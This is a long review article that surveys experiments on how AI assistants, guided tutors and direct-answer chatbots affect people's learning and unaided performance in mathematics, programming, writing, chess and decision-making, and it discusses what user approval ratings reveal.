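| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
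|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Later papers don't always use the corrected result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, gives a loss of 0.42 standard deviations for the trials as a whole. That matches the first fractions experiment and the reading experiment, but the corrected fractions experiment, the largest of the three, found a loss of only 0.19.

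### What the lost points could mean

A skipped problem counts as unsolved, so a lower score can mean that people couldn't solve the problems or that they didn't try. In all three experiments, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in solving. Giving up could therefore explain up to about half of the loss, if people would have solved the problems they skipped. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than before, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do.

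But the participants had little reason to persist, because they earned a fixed payment of a few dollars and knew that wrong answers would not reduce it. Someone who has just watched a chatbot solve 12 fraction problems may reasonably decide that three more aren't worth the effort, and might still try hard in an exam.

Lack of practice could explain much of the rest. The control group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice in both fractions experiments. Practice may therefore have helped the control group, without the assistant having damaged any ability people already had. Missing that practice would still harm a student doing homework.

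The instructions may have contributed too. In the second experiment, the researchers encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time. They told the AI group to use the assistant however they liked, including to get answers. People who had been writing out their steps may have kept doing so during the test.

The test also came straight after practice, so nobody knows whether the loss would last until the next day or grow over months of use. Loading the solutions into the assistant made copying unusually easy, although a student who pastes homework into a current chatbot has a similar experience.

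### People who took answers and people who asked for hints

In the corrected fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they had mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The other 12% said they hadn't used it, and they solved 89%. Those who mainly sought answers also skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints or clarifications.

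Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these figures don't establish that answers do harm and hints are harmless. The people who ignored the assistant had the same practice as the control group, yet they solved 89% of the problems, compared with the control group's 77%, most likely because they were more able or more motivated in the first place. The people who asked for hints may also have been more able or motivated, in which case their apparently normal result could hide a loss. All the groups did about equally well on the pretest, but it had just three easy problems, which makes it a poor measure of who will persist with harder ones.

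*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) comes closer to testing whether taking fewer answers helps. Participants who received metacognitive feedback, meant to make them notice how they were thinking, took the solution from an assistant on fewer problems. They also did better on six later questions without the assistant. A reward for effort had no significant effect on either outcome. The feedback may also have helped in other ways, so the improvement may not have come from taking fewer answers. Ordinary access to an assistant did not significantly change unaided performance in this experiment, so the loss that Liu and colleagues found doesn't always appear.

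### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 mostly junior software engineers learning a new tool. The engineers regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half had access to an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

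The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. The group without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them, which may have taught them how. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

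Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
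| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well on the quiz as the engineers without AI, and finished slightly sooner. This fits the idea that explanations preserve learning when the learner still does the work. However, the groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the AI. People who ask about concepts may do well on quizzes anyway.

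The two people with the highest average asked follow-up questions to check their understanding, though the assistant didn't prompt them to. Otherwise, they worked much like the people who had the assistant write everything. An assistant that asked "Do you see why this line is needed?" might lead more users to check their understanding, but this experiment didn't test one.

Goedecke, a software engineer, questions some of the conclusions in *How does AI impact skill formation?* Half of the AI group spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand, and when they are excluded, the remaining AI users were 25% faster. The model was GPT-4o, which was dated when the study took place. Goedecke accepts that people who hand over a task learn less from it, but points out that they can do more tasks. If an engineer learns 75% as much from each task, they need to complete a third more tasks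 to learn the same amount. This assumes that what they learn from each task accumulates, but an engineer who never learns to find errors may not make up for it by delegating more work.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 programming students right after a coding session, in which some of them used ChatGPT, and again later. Students without AI did better on the quiz both times. One question asked them to recall a line of the code they had submitted. In the first test, 85% of the students without AI recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. In the second, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering a particular line is a weak measure of programming skill, though, and people unsurprisingly remember code better when they wrote it.

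### Better essays without more knowledge

An assistant can improve people's work without measurably changing how much they learn. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 117 university students to four groups for a writing task. One group had ChatGPT, one could chat with a human expert, one had writing analysis tools, and one had no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about the topic, how well they could apply that knowledge elsewhere, or how interested they were in the task.

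The phrase "metacognitive laziness" comes from how the students worked. Metacognition means thinking about your own thinking, for example by planning an essay or checking whether a paragraph makes sense. The groups differed in how often and in what order they did such things, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes the ChatGPT group as monitoring its own work less. Fan and colleagues suggest that relying on ChatGPT may lead students to stop doing this kind of thinking for themselves, but they did not show that it made the students worse at metacognition.

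The finding of no difference in learning is also weak. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 29 students. A comparison of two groups that size has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The study could easily have missed an effect, in either direction, as large as any that Liu and colleagues found.

In a much more famous essay experiment, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The researchers recorded electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and estimated connectivity, which is how closely the signals from different parts of the brain vary together. Connectivity was weakest in the ChatGPT group, whose members also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling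 what they had written. The researchers coined the term "cognitive debt" for this reduced engagement.

Weaker connectivity while ChatGPT is doing a task doesn't show that a person's brain has changed, because the person may just be doing less of the work. To test for a lasting effect, the researchers took ChatGPT away in a fourth session. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on AI use, cites the study as evidence of lingering effects when people who had used ChatGPT later wrote without it. But only 18 of the 54 participants came to that session, and only some of them switched from ChatGPT to no tools.

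In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) question the original study's small sample and EEG methods, and whether other researchers could reproduce its analysis. They also point out inconsistencies in how it reports its results. The finding that people remember less of an essay they didn't write is plausible, and it resembles the result for programming students. But the study provides little evidence that using ChatGPT causes a lasting loss of ability.

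### Learning from summaries and from web links

An assistant's answer also saves people from finding and comparing sources. Marketing professors Melumad and Yun studied how this affects learning in seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In most of them, according to Melumad's article for ScienceAlert, participants learned about a practical topic, such as growing a vegetable garden. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a language model such as ChatGPT or an ordinary Google search. Participants then wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

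According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, people who had used a language model wrote less informative advice, and felt less invested in it, than people who had used web links. The difference remained in some experiments where the chatbot and the links contained identical facts, which suggests that combining information from several pages helps people learn it.

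This research compares two ways of getting information, so it is closer to an assistant's choice between giving a finished answer and leaving the user some work. But the researchers judged the depth of participants' knowledge from self-reports and from advice the participants wrote, which both people and software assessed. Someone who has just read a neat summary may write only a little advice because the summary seemed to cover everything, even if they could answer questions about the topic just as well. And a friend who wants to grow vegetables may find the summary more useful than the advice.

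### An experiment in which students learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some could use AI, including a ChatGPT account already open on the computer, while the others had only ordinary sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Supervisors watched both groups. Everyone then took a short test without any resources, and a week later almost all came back for an unannounced test and a second essay, again without AI.

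On the first test, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were ahead by 3.9 points, and their unaided essays were also slightly better. These later results fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some students, more of them in the AI group, broke the rules on the first test, but nobody did a week later. Leaving out the rule-breakers reduces the AI group's advantage on the first test by between a few percent and almost half, depending on who counts as one.

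How the students used the assistant may explain the different result. Most people in Liu and colleagues' experiment took answers from it, whereas the Middlebury students most often had ChatGPT explain something. The students could also win money by doing well on the tests, so they had a reason to learn. Everyone had the same amount of time and nearly everyone used all of it, so students who spent less time writing could spend more time reading and searching. At home, a student might spend the time saved on something else. Contractor and Reyes say their result does not mean widespread AI use will increase learning overall.

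They also read the ChatGPT logs and found that 9% of AI users, about six students, had it do the work for them. These students submitted excellent essays in the first session, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students without AI. This fits the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's engineers, but the group is small and, like the engineers, these students had chosen how to use the assistant.

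The Middlebury experiment also bears on whether approval can guide training, because it shows that students can approve of a tool that helps them learn. Students allowed to use AI learned more as a group and enjoyed the task somewhat more, and 88% of those who used it found it helpful. In the Harvard physics classes, by contrast, students felt they learned more from the method that taught them less. But the Middlebury students who had not been allowed to use AI overestimated its benefit, guessing that it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect.

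### Better assignments are not evidence of learning

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, August 2026) reports a trial with 1,053 first-year students, run by researchers at OpenAI and Bocconi University in Italy. The students wrote recommendations of up to 180 words on how the university's merchandise shop could attract more alumni. Some classes could use ChatGPT, some first received a short training in causal reasoning (explaining why an idea should work and when it would fail), some had both, and some had neither. Master's students graded the recommendations from 1 to 5.

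The estimated score was 2.09 for students with neither ChatGPT nor the training, and ChatGPT raised it by 0.86. Recommendations written with ChatGPT were also closer to those of three experts. The training did not improve grades, but students who received it explained their reasoning better and had more varied ideas, whether or not they could use ChatGPT. The researchers assigned whole classes, and only three classes had ChatGPT without the training, so the evidence is less precise than if the same number of students had been assigned individually.

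All of the graded work came from the session in which students had ChatGPT. They never did a similar task without it, so the trial did not measure their unaided ability. Its results don't conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose AI group also did better while it had the assistant. Asirvatham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether students learned anything or only got better text.

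OpenAI's account of the trial, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), says that students weren't simply handing their assignments over to AI, but the published results don't establish how much of the thinking the students did. The company accepts that when AI can produce polished work, a final answer reveals less about what a student understands. Earlier in the year, OpenAI announced a set of measures for tracking how ChatGPT affects learning over time and said that what matters is whether the gains last, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026).

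In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game in which they tried to hold as many of the 64 discs as possible. Those with AI help finished with 27 discs on average, compared with 22 for those without it, but they had no reliable advantage once the help was removed. Among the people who had used AI, those who did better with it tended to do worse alone. Even after playing unaided, the AI group rated their own success more highly than the others did. Users could therefore remain satisfied even when the assistant has taught them nothing.

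### Combining the experiments

Several meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, report large benefits from chatbots. *The calculator analogy* mentions four from 2025 that found moderate to large improvements in achievement. In *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, language models used as personalized learning aids improved knowledge by an average of 0.53 standard deviations across 12 randomized trials. But the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly show anything from a large loss to a very large gain, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

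*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies of programming education and found an average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error that ran from a small loss to a moderate gain. The average is hard to interpret because some of the studies let students keep the assistant during the test, so those students' scores reflect how well the student and the assistant do together. The researchers describe this difference between studies as critical to understanding the result.

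Contractor and Reyes pooled only randomized experiments that tested people without AI. Across 14 studies besides their own, people who had practiced with AI did 0.19 standard deviations better on average, and the margin of error excluded zero. This is the best available estimate for unaided performance, and it counts against the view that AI help usually leaves people less able. The average gain is about as large as the loss in the corrected fractions experiment.

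A positive average effect across experiments doesn't show that direct answers are good for learning. As Contractor and Reyes point out, many experiments in this field used specially designed tools, such as a tutor in a Turkish mathematics trial that gave hints instead of solutions, or a chess program that offered tips at key moments. If guided tutors help learning and direct answers harm it, the average of the two could still be positive.

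## Trials of tutors that guide instead of answering

Few chatbot trials have compared an assistant that gives learners the solution with one that doesn't, but researchers had studied the same choice for decades in older tutoring software.

### Tutoring software before chatbots

Researchers classify older tutoring programs by how closely they follow a student's work. An answer-based program marks only the final answer right or wrong and, despite its name, doesn't supply answers. A step-based program responds to each line of working. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* gives the example of a form in which each blank is one step and has its own feedback and hints. For the garden problem, the student might fill in the length, then the area, then the equation. A substep-based program also discusses the reasoning behind a step, for example by asking why the student multiplied the two sides.

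Many researchers expected more interaction to produce more learning. In a talk on this idea, VanLehn (2008) cited a 1984 finding by Benjamin Bloom that four weeks with a human tutor raised results by two standard deviations compared with classroom teaching. That would put the average tutored student ahead of about 98% of students taught in a classroom.

Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist, checked the idea against published experiments in a 2011 review. Slides by VanLehn (2012) give the averages for each type of program compared with no tutoring:

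| Type of program | Average benefit (standard deviations) | Share of comparisons that were statistically reliable | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-based | 0.76 | 68% | 28 |
| Substep-based | 0.40 | 54% | 26 |
| Answer-based | 0.31 | 40% | 165 |

The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* puts the average effect size for human tutors at 0.79, far below Bloom's result and almost the same as for step-based programs. The average for substep-based programs is lower, but the averages come from different experiments with different students and subjects. VanLehn concluded that human, step-based and substep-based tutoring are about equally effective. Students seem to benefit from writing out each step and learning whether it is right, while further discussion of each step seems to add little.

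*When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) compared dialogue with reading in seven experiments on physics. Some students worked through questions with a human tutor or a program that conversed in ordinary language, while others studied texts that covered the same content. When the material suited the students' level, dialogue was not reliably better than text. Dialogue was much better when beginners studied material written for people who had already taken college physics.

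These experiments come closer than most to isolating the effect of asking questions, because both groups received the same content. They suggest that a Socratic tutor is not necessarily better than a good explanation, and helps most when the explanation is too hard for the student. But students in the laboratory had to read the text, while a student at home can copy the last line of a solution without reading the rest.

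Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven (2007) named the question of when to give help and when to withhold it the "assistance dilemma", and found no general rule for resolving it. Their own tutoring programs gave hints in sequence, starting with a general pointer and ending with the answer. Many students clicked straight through to the last hint.

An impatient student can in this way turn a program that offers hints into a direct-answer assistant. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) called this and similar tricks gaming the system, and found that students who did it tended to learn less. Those students may already have been struggling or uninterested, so the gaming was not necessarily the cause. Students can still learn from seeing the answer. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) found that students who paused to think after the final hint tended to learn more, perhaps because they treated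 it as a worked example.

### A guarded tutor and ordinary GPT-4

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known trial with a chatbot. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey took part in the fall of 2023.

Students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's material. In each session, a teacher explained a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then practiced and took an exam on the same concepts without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades, so students could gain marks right away by copying answers during practice, as they can with homework.

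During practice, the control group had only textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that looked like ordinary ChatGPT, with a short instruction to act as a math tutor. The third group had GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions that teachers had helped write. It had the correct solution to each problem and had to give hints step by step without revealing the answer.

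| Group | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No reliable difference |

The percentages are relative. If the control group had averaged 60 points out of 100 on the exam, a 17% loss would have brought the GPT Base group down to about 50.

The guards removed most or all of the harm but didn't raise exam scores above the control group's. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), a paper about a campus tutor, warns against reading the result as evidence that guarded tutoring improved learning. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as the control group, who used a textbook, but about the same on the exam. Judging the tutor by students' practice work would have greatly overestimated its benefit.

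Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* that most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, whereas students with GPT Tutor more often attempted the problem and asked for help. This difference in the chat logs may explain why GPT Base did harm.

The two versions differed in accuracy as well as in hints. GPT Base gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, and students often copied its mistakes without noticing them. GPT Tutor avoided this problem because it had the solutions. Part of the exam loss could come from studying wrong answers, but the trial had no group whose assistant gave correct solutions on request to test this. In the corrected fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, the assistant had every solution, and people who had used it still did slightly worse than the control group. Wrong answers are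 unlikely to explain the whole loss in Turkey, but they may explain why it was larger.

Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023. This could reduce the harm, since students would see correct working, or increase it by making copying more attractive. The trial took place in one school, when chatbots were new to most students. Each exam came right after the practice, so the trial doesn't show what students remembered a month later.

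### What the Turkish students thought they had learned

The students' own judgments would have been a poor guide to which version taught them more. Those with GPT Base didn't realize it had made them learn less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam, according to The Hechinger Report. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that high achievers were over-optimistic too.

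These results suggest that people don't always dislike being guided. The Turkish students with the guided tutor felt that they had done better, whereas students in the Harvard physics classes felt they had learned less when they had to try problems first. One possible reason for the difference is that the tutor made practice go well, so the hints felt like progress, while the physics students struggled in front of their classmates.

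If a company had surveyed the two groups that had an assistant, approval ratings might even have favored the guided tutor, though for the wrong reason. Each student used only one version, so the survey can't show which they would have chosen if both had been available and a grade had depended on the next answer.

### A button that reveals the best move

Two of the same researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, worked with Stefanos Poulidis on a longer trial that comes closer to testing that choice. They gave 216 chess club members a training app for 12 weeks. The players had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. Mirjam Glessmer, who researches teaching, writes in a blog post that they could earn bonuses of up to $150 (*Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*).

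All players faced a chess engine matched to their level. At important positions, the app alerted them that a best move existed, without naming it. After the player moved, the app either confirmed that they had found it or revealed it with an explanation. Half of the players, chosen at random, also had a button that showed the best move before they moved. The button was the only difference between the groups, according to Poulidis's *Research platform overview*.

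Players without the button improved by 64%, and those with it improved by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference remained when the researchers retested players weeks after the training ended. Few experiments on AI and learning have included such a late test.

Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players used the button to ask for about five moves per game in the first week and 11 in the last. They did better in training games at first than the group without the button, but that group eventually caught up. The loss in learning came mainly from requests in positions that were hard for the player but still manageable. Asking about very easy or hopelessly hard positions made little difference, which fits the idea that a difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it.

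Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said using it made success feel less rewarding. Some of the lost learning may therefore come from playing fewer games, as well as from thinking less during each one. Players who had spent more time on chess before the trial lost less learning, but being more skilled did not reduce the loss.

The trial isolates the effect of answers on demand well. It does not isolate the effect of questions, since both groups received the same alerts and neither had a tutor that asked them to explain their thinking. The more successful group also saw the best move every time they missed it at an important position, but only after trying to find it themselves. As in the Harvard physics classes, an attempt followed by the solution worked well.

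Both groups also improved more than club members who had no access to the app. Those members were not part of the experiment and may have been less keen, so this comparison is weaker than the one between the two groups. Still, it suggests that even the version with the button was probably better than no extra training.

The players knew how the button was affecting them. One told the researchers that "using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of those who had used the button picked a version with no tips, the most popular choice. Glessmer interprets this to mean that they wanted to remove the temptation to use it.

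This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between impulsive and considered choices. A developer who counted clicks would have seen the feature become more popular every month, even though the players, if asked what they wanted next time, would have said to remove it. Their considered choice may not have been the best one either, because a version with no tips would also lack the alerts and the explanations after each move.

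Chess may make the problem look worse than it is elsewhere, because the engine's move is almost certainly right and immediately helps the player towards a win. Glessmer suggests that an assistant might do less harm when there is no single correct answer and the assistant offers points to consider. Homework in mathematics and programming is more like chess.

Hamsa Bastani suggests making players wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how many they can request. Both ideas are plausible, but the trial tested only the effect of having the hint button, so it doesn't show how well a delay or a limit would work.

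### Guided tutors compared with studying without AI

Companies have mostly compared their guided modes with ordinary study. Such trials can show whether a product helps, but not whether its questions are the reason.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the company's test of ChatGPT's study mode, which uses written instructions telling the model to guide students step by step and check their understanding. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some used one of two versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. The control group used resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off.

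In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group, for example 69 points instead of 60. They also did somewhat better in neuroscience, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. OpenAI mentions technical problems that reduced the time some neuroscience students spent with study mode. These are early results from a company testing its own product, and a benefit in one of two subjects is modest evidence.

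No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the improvement in microeconomics could come from having any capable chatbot. Students can ask a chatbot about exactly what they don't understand, which is harder with a video. The Middlebury students in the previous section also learned somewhat more with AI, without a study mode.

Google and Fab AI ran a larger trial of Gemini's Guided Learning feature in Sierra Leone, which they describe in *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The trial included 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Half the classrooms used the feature in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. An outside organization, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests, and calculated the scores without knowing which students had used Gemini.

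Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error ran from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true benefit could be anything from tiny to large. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 with results at both the start and the end. That leaves out about a fifth of those who enrolled, which could affect the result if different kinds of students dropped out of the two groups.

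According to Google's analysis, 76.4% of Gemini's messages posed a guiding question and only 2.1% gave a direct solution. Students tried to get answers out of it in just 5% of conversations. The Turkish students with GPT Base behaved very differently, but they worked alone, for a grade, and with an assistant that would give them answers.

The Sierra Leone trial changed much more than the tutor's use of questions. Teachers set the goals of each lesson and wrote prompts to start the conversation. Students worked with Gemini in pairs, then discussed the material as a class, and the teacher summarized the main points. The control classrooms continued with their usual lessons, although their teachers had received the same training. Google describes the combination as "not a technological fix" and considers the teachers' part essential. An ordinary chatbot in the same lessons might have done equally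 well, or the pair work and discussion might have helped without any chatbot.

Students who started at a higher level benefited more. The estimated gain was 0.26 standard deviations for a student at the average starting level, and it rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation above that. For a student one standard deviation below average, the estimate was only about 0.06. Weaker students may need more explanation first, because answering a guiding question takes some knowledge of the subject and enough reading ability to understand the question. Google suspects that motivation, reading and experience with computers also matter.

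Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues at Harvard built an AI tutor for an introductory physics course and compared it with active classes, in which students worked with an instructor and one another. Students learned more with the tutor, and Miller told the university's newspaper that the result was "shocking, and super exciting" because the course was already very well taught (Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course*, 2024). In the summary of a talk on the trial, Miller and Kestin report learning gains approaching one standard deviation, better engagement and faster learning.

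This benefit is much larger than in the other trials, but the researchers measured it immediately after the lessons. Each student also had their own tutor built around those lessons, so the material, pace and setting all differed from the class. Both groups had to think about the problems, and neither had a chatbot that just gave the solution, so the trial compares two ways of guiding students.

An AI tutor that guides students can also work under human supervision. In Google and Eedi's UK classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), an AI model drafted messages to students, and human tutors approved the vast majority without edits, which is good evidence that the messages were suitable. The researchers say that measuring lasting effects on learning would require a different design, in which each student gets one kind of support throughout.

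### Choosing the next problem

A tutor can also help by deciding what a student should practice. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues tested this in a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani worked on this trial too.

All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was supposed to withhold an answer until the student had made a substantial effort. One group worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other group, a program chose each problem's difficulty from four levels.

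The program estimated how much each student knew at the start of a topic, how fast they were learning, and how far they were likely to get. It updated the estimate using the student's serious attempts at each problem and the quality of their conversation with the chatbot. For example, it treated repeated requests for the answer differently from questions about why a line of code worked. The program then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the best predicted result, and assigned its first problem. It repeated the process after the student solved that problem.

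On a written exam without any devices, the group with personalized problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the other group, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.28. The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 students who joined. It excluded those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or could not be compared fairly with the rest. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many students they lost.

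Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but students with personalized problems spent more time on them and made more attempts. They also had more productive conversations with the chatbot, although its instructions were the same in both groups. Suitable problems may have given them better reasons to ask for explanations. This part of the evidence is less certain because the researchers randomized the order of the problems, not the amount of effort.

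Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students with programming experience gained almost nothing. In Sierra Leone, the stronger students gained most. The trials differ too much to compare directly, but a program that adjusts the difficulty can give beginners tasks they can do, which a tutor that only asks questions may not.

The Taipei trial studied practice problems, and it isolates the effect it studied better than the company trials do. Everyone had the same guarded chatbot, so the trial can't show whether withholding answers helped or harmed. Its results show that a tutor can teach better without asking more questions, and that better practice may explain some of the success of other guided tutors.

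It also describes a case where guidance got stuck. A student said they had no idea how to start writing code to tell whether a number is odd. The chatbot suggested using the remainder and confirmed that an "if" statement would work. When the student asked for the answer, the chatbot asked what they had tried. A full explanation might have been better for a beginner at that point. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) found no earlier research on whether guarded tutors change their help when a student stays stuck.

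### Getting students to use a guided tutor

Most of these trials gave students a reason to keep using the tutor or made it hard to leave. In Turkey, the school provided the laptops and each group had only one program. Students in Taipei had to solve each problem before moving on, could not copy and paste, and were working toward a certificate they could use in college applications. The chess players could earn money.

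In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classrooms used the feature for at least the 12 hours Google had requested. Google had expected far less, because only about 5% of people typically take up a new educational tool or program voluntarily. But teachers ran these sessions during class, so the 69% doesn't show how many students would turn on the feature at home. In OpenAI's trial, where participants' rewards did not depend on their exam results, the use of study mode varied even within sessions set aside for it.

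Even an effective tutor could do little for a school if few students use it. Google estimates that students who completed the full 12 hours gained 0.38 standard deviations. If only 5% of a school's students did so and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be about 0.02. The few who volunteered might also be the students who needed the tutor least, like the highly motivated chess players who lost less when they had the button.

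Students can turn off the study mode in a commercial assistant when homework is due, and a school that locks it on can't stop them from opening another assistant in a new browser tab. A guided mode in a general assistant is therefore more like the chess app with the button than the one without it.

The choice to use a study mode also affects what companies can learn from approval. People who keep the mode on want guidance, so their ratings could help a developer tell which of the tutor's questions are good. Students who leave it because they want the answer will rate something else, or nothing. If the company trains one model on all its users' ratings, those from the many users who asked for quick answers could easily outweigh the ratings of the few who chose to be taught.

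## Experiments on questions, delays and agreement in decisions

Researchers can test people's judgment by giving them an adviser that is sometimes wrong by design and checking whether they can tell its good advice from its bad.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

In medicine, a cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment, such as a checklist or a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether such steps make people more careful with AI advice. Its 199 participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace for 75% of the meals and suggested replacing a different one for the rest.

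In the simple versions, participants saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons immediately. In the versions with an extra step, they had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Another version had no AI. Each person tried two versions.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
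| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The extra steps made people less likely to accept bad advice, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. The steps also didn't improve decisions overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with an extra step and 72% without one. The steps may have led people to reject some good advice too.

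That five-point difference is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it were real, an extra step would make decisions worse on average whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile where accepting bad advice does much more damage than rejecting good advice, as in medical diagnosis.

### Did people dislike the steps that helped them?

The experiment is well known for a conflict between approval and good judgment. According to its abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice. The detailed results are less clear. On a five-point scale, people's wish to use the system frequently averaged 3.78 when they saw the suggestion immediately and 3.62 with an extra step. Trust averaged 3.91 and 3.72 respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but people found the systems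 with an extra step more complex. The three extra steps did not differ significantly from one another in ratings or results, so no single design came out worst.

The main evidence for the conflict is that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. But this is a correlation, and some people may be more trusting in general, so they would both rate a system highly and follow its mistakes, whatever its design.

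Buçinca and colleagues found stronger evidence when they divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among the half who enjoy it more, an extra step raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. For the other half, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Yet the first group liked and trusted systems with an extra step significantly less than systems without one, while the second group rated both about equally. A company that trained an assistant on these ratings would end up removing the extra step for the people who benefited most from it.

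The difference in benefit between the two halves depends on the measure, though. If people only had to identify the right ingredient, without choosing the best replacement, both halves improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

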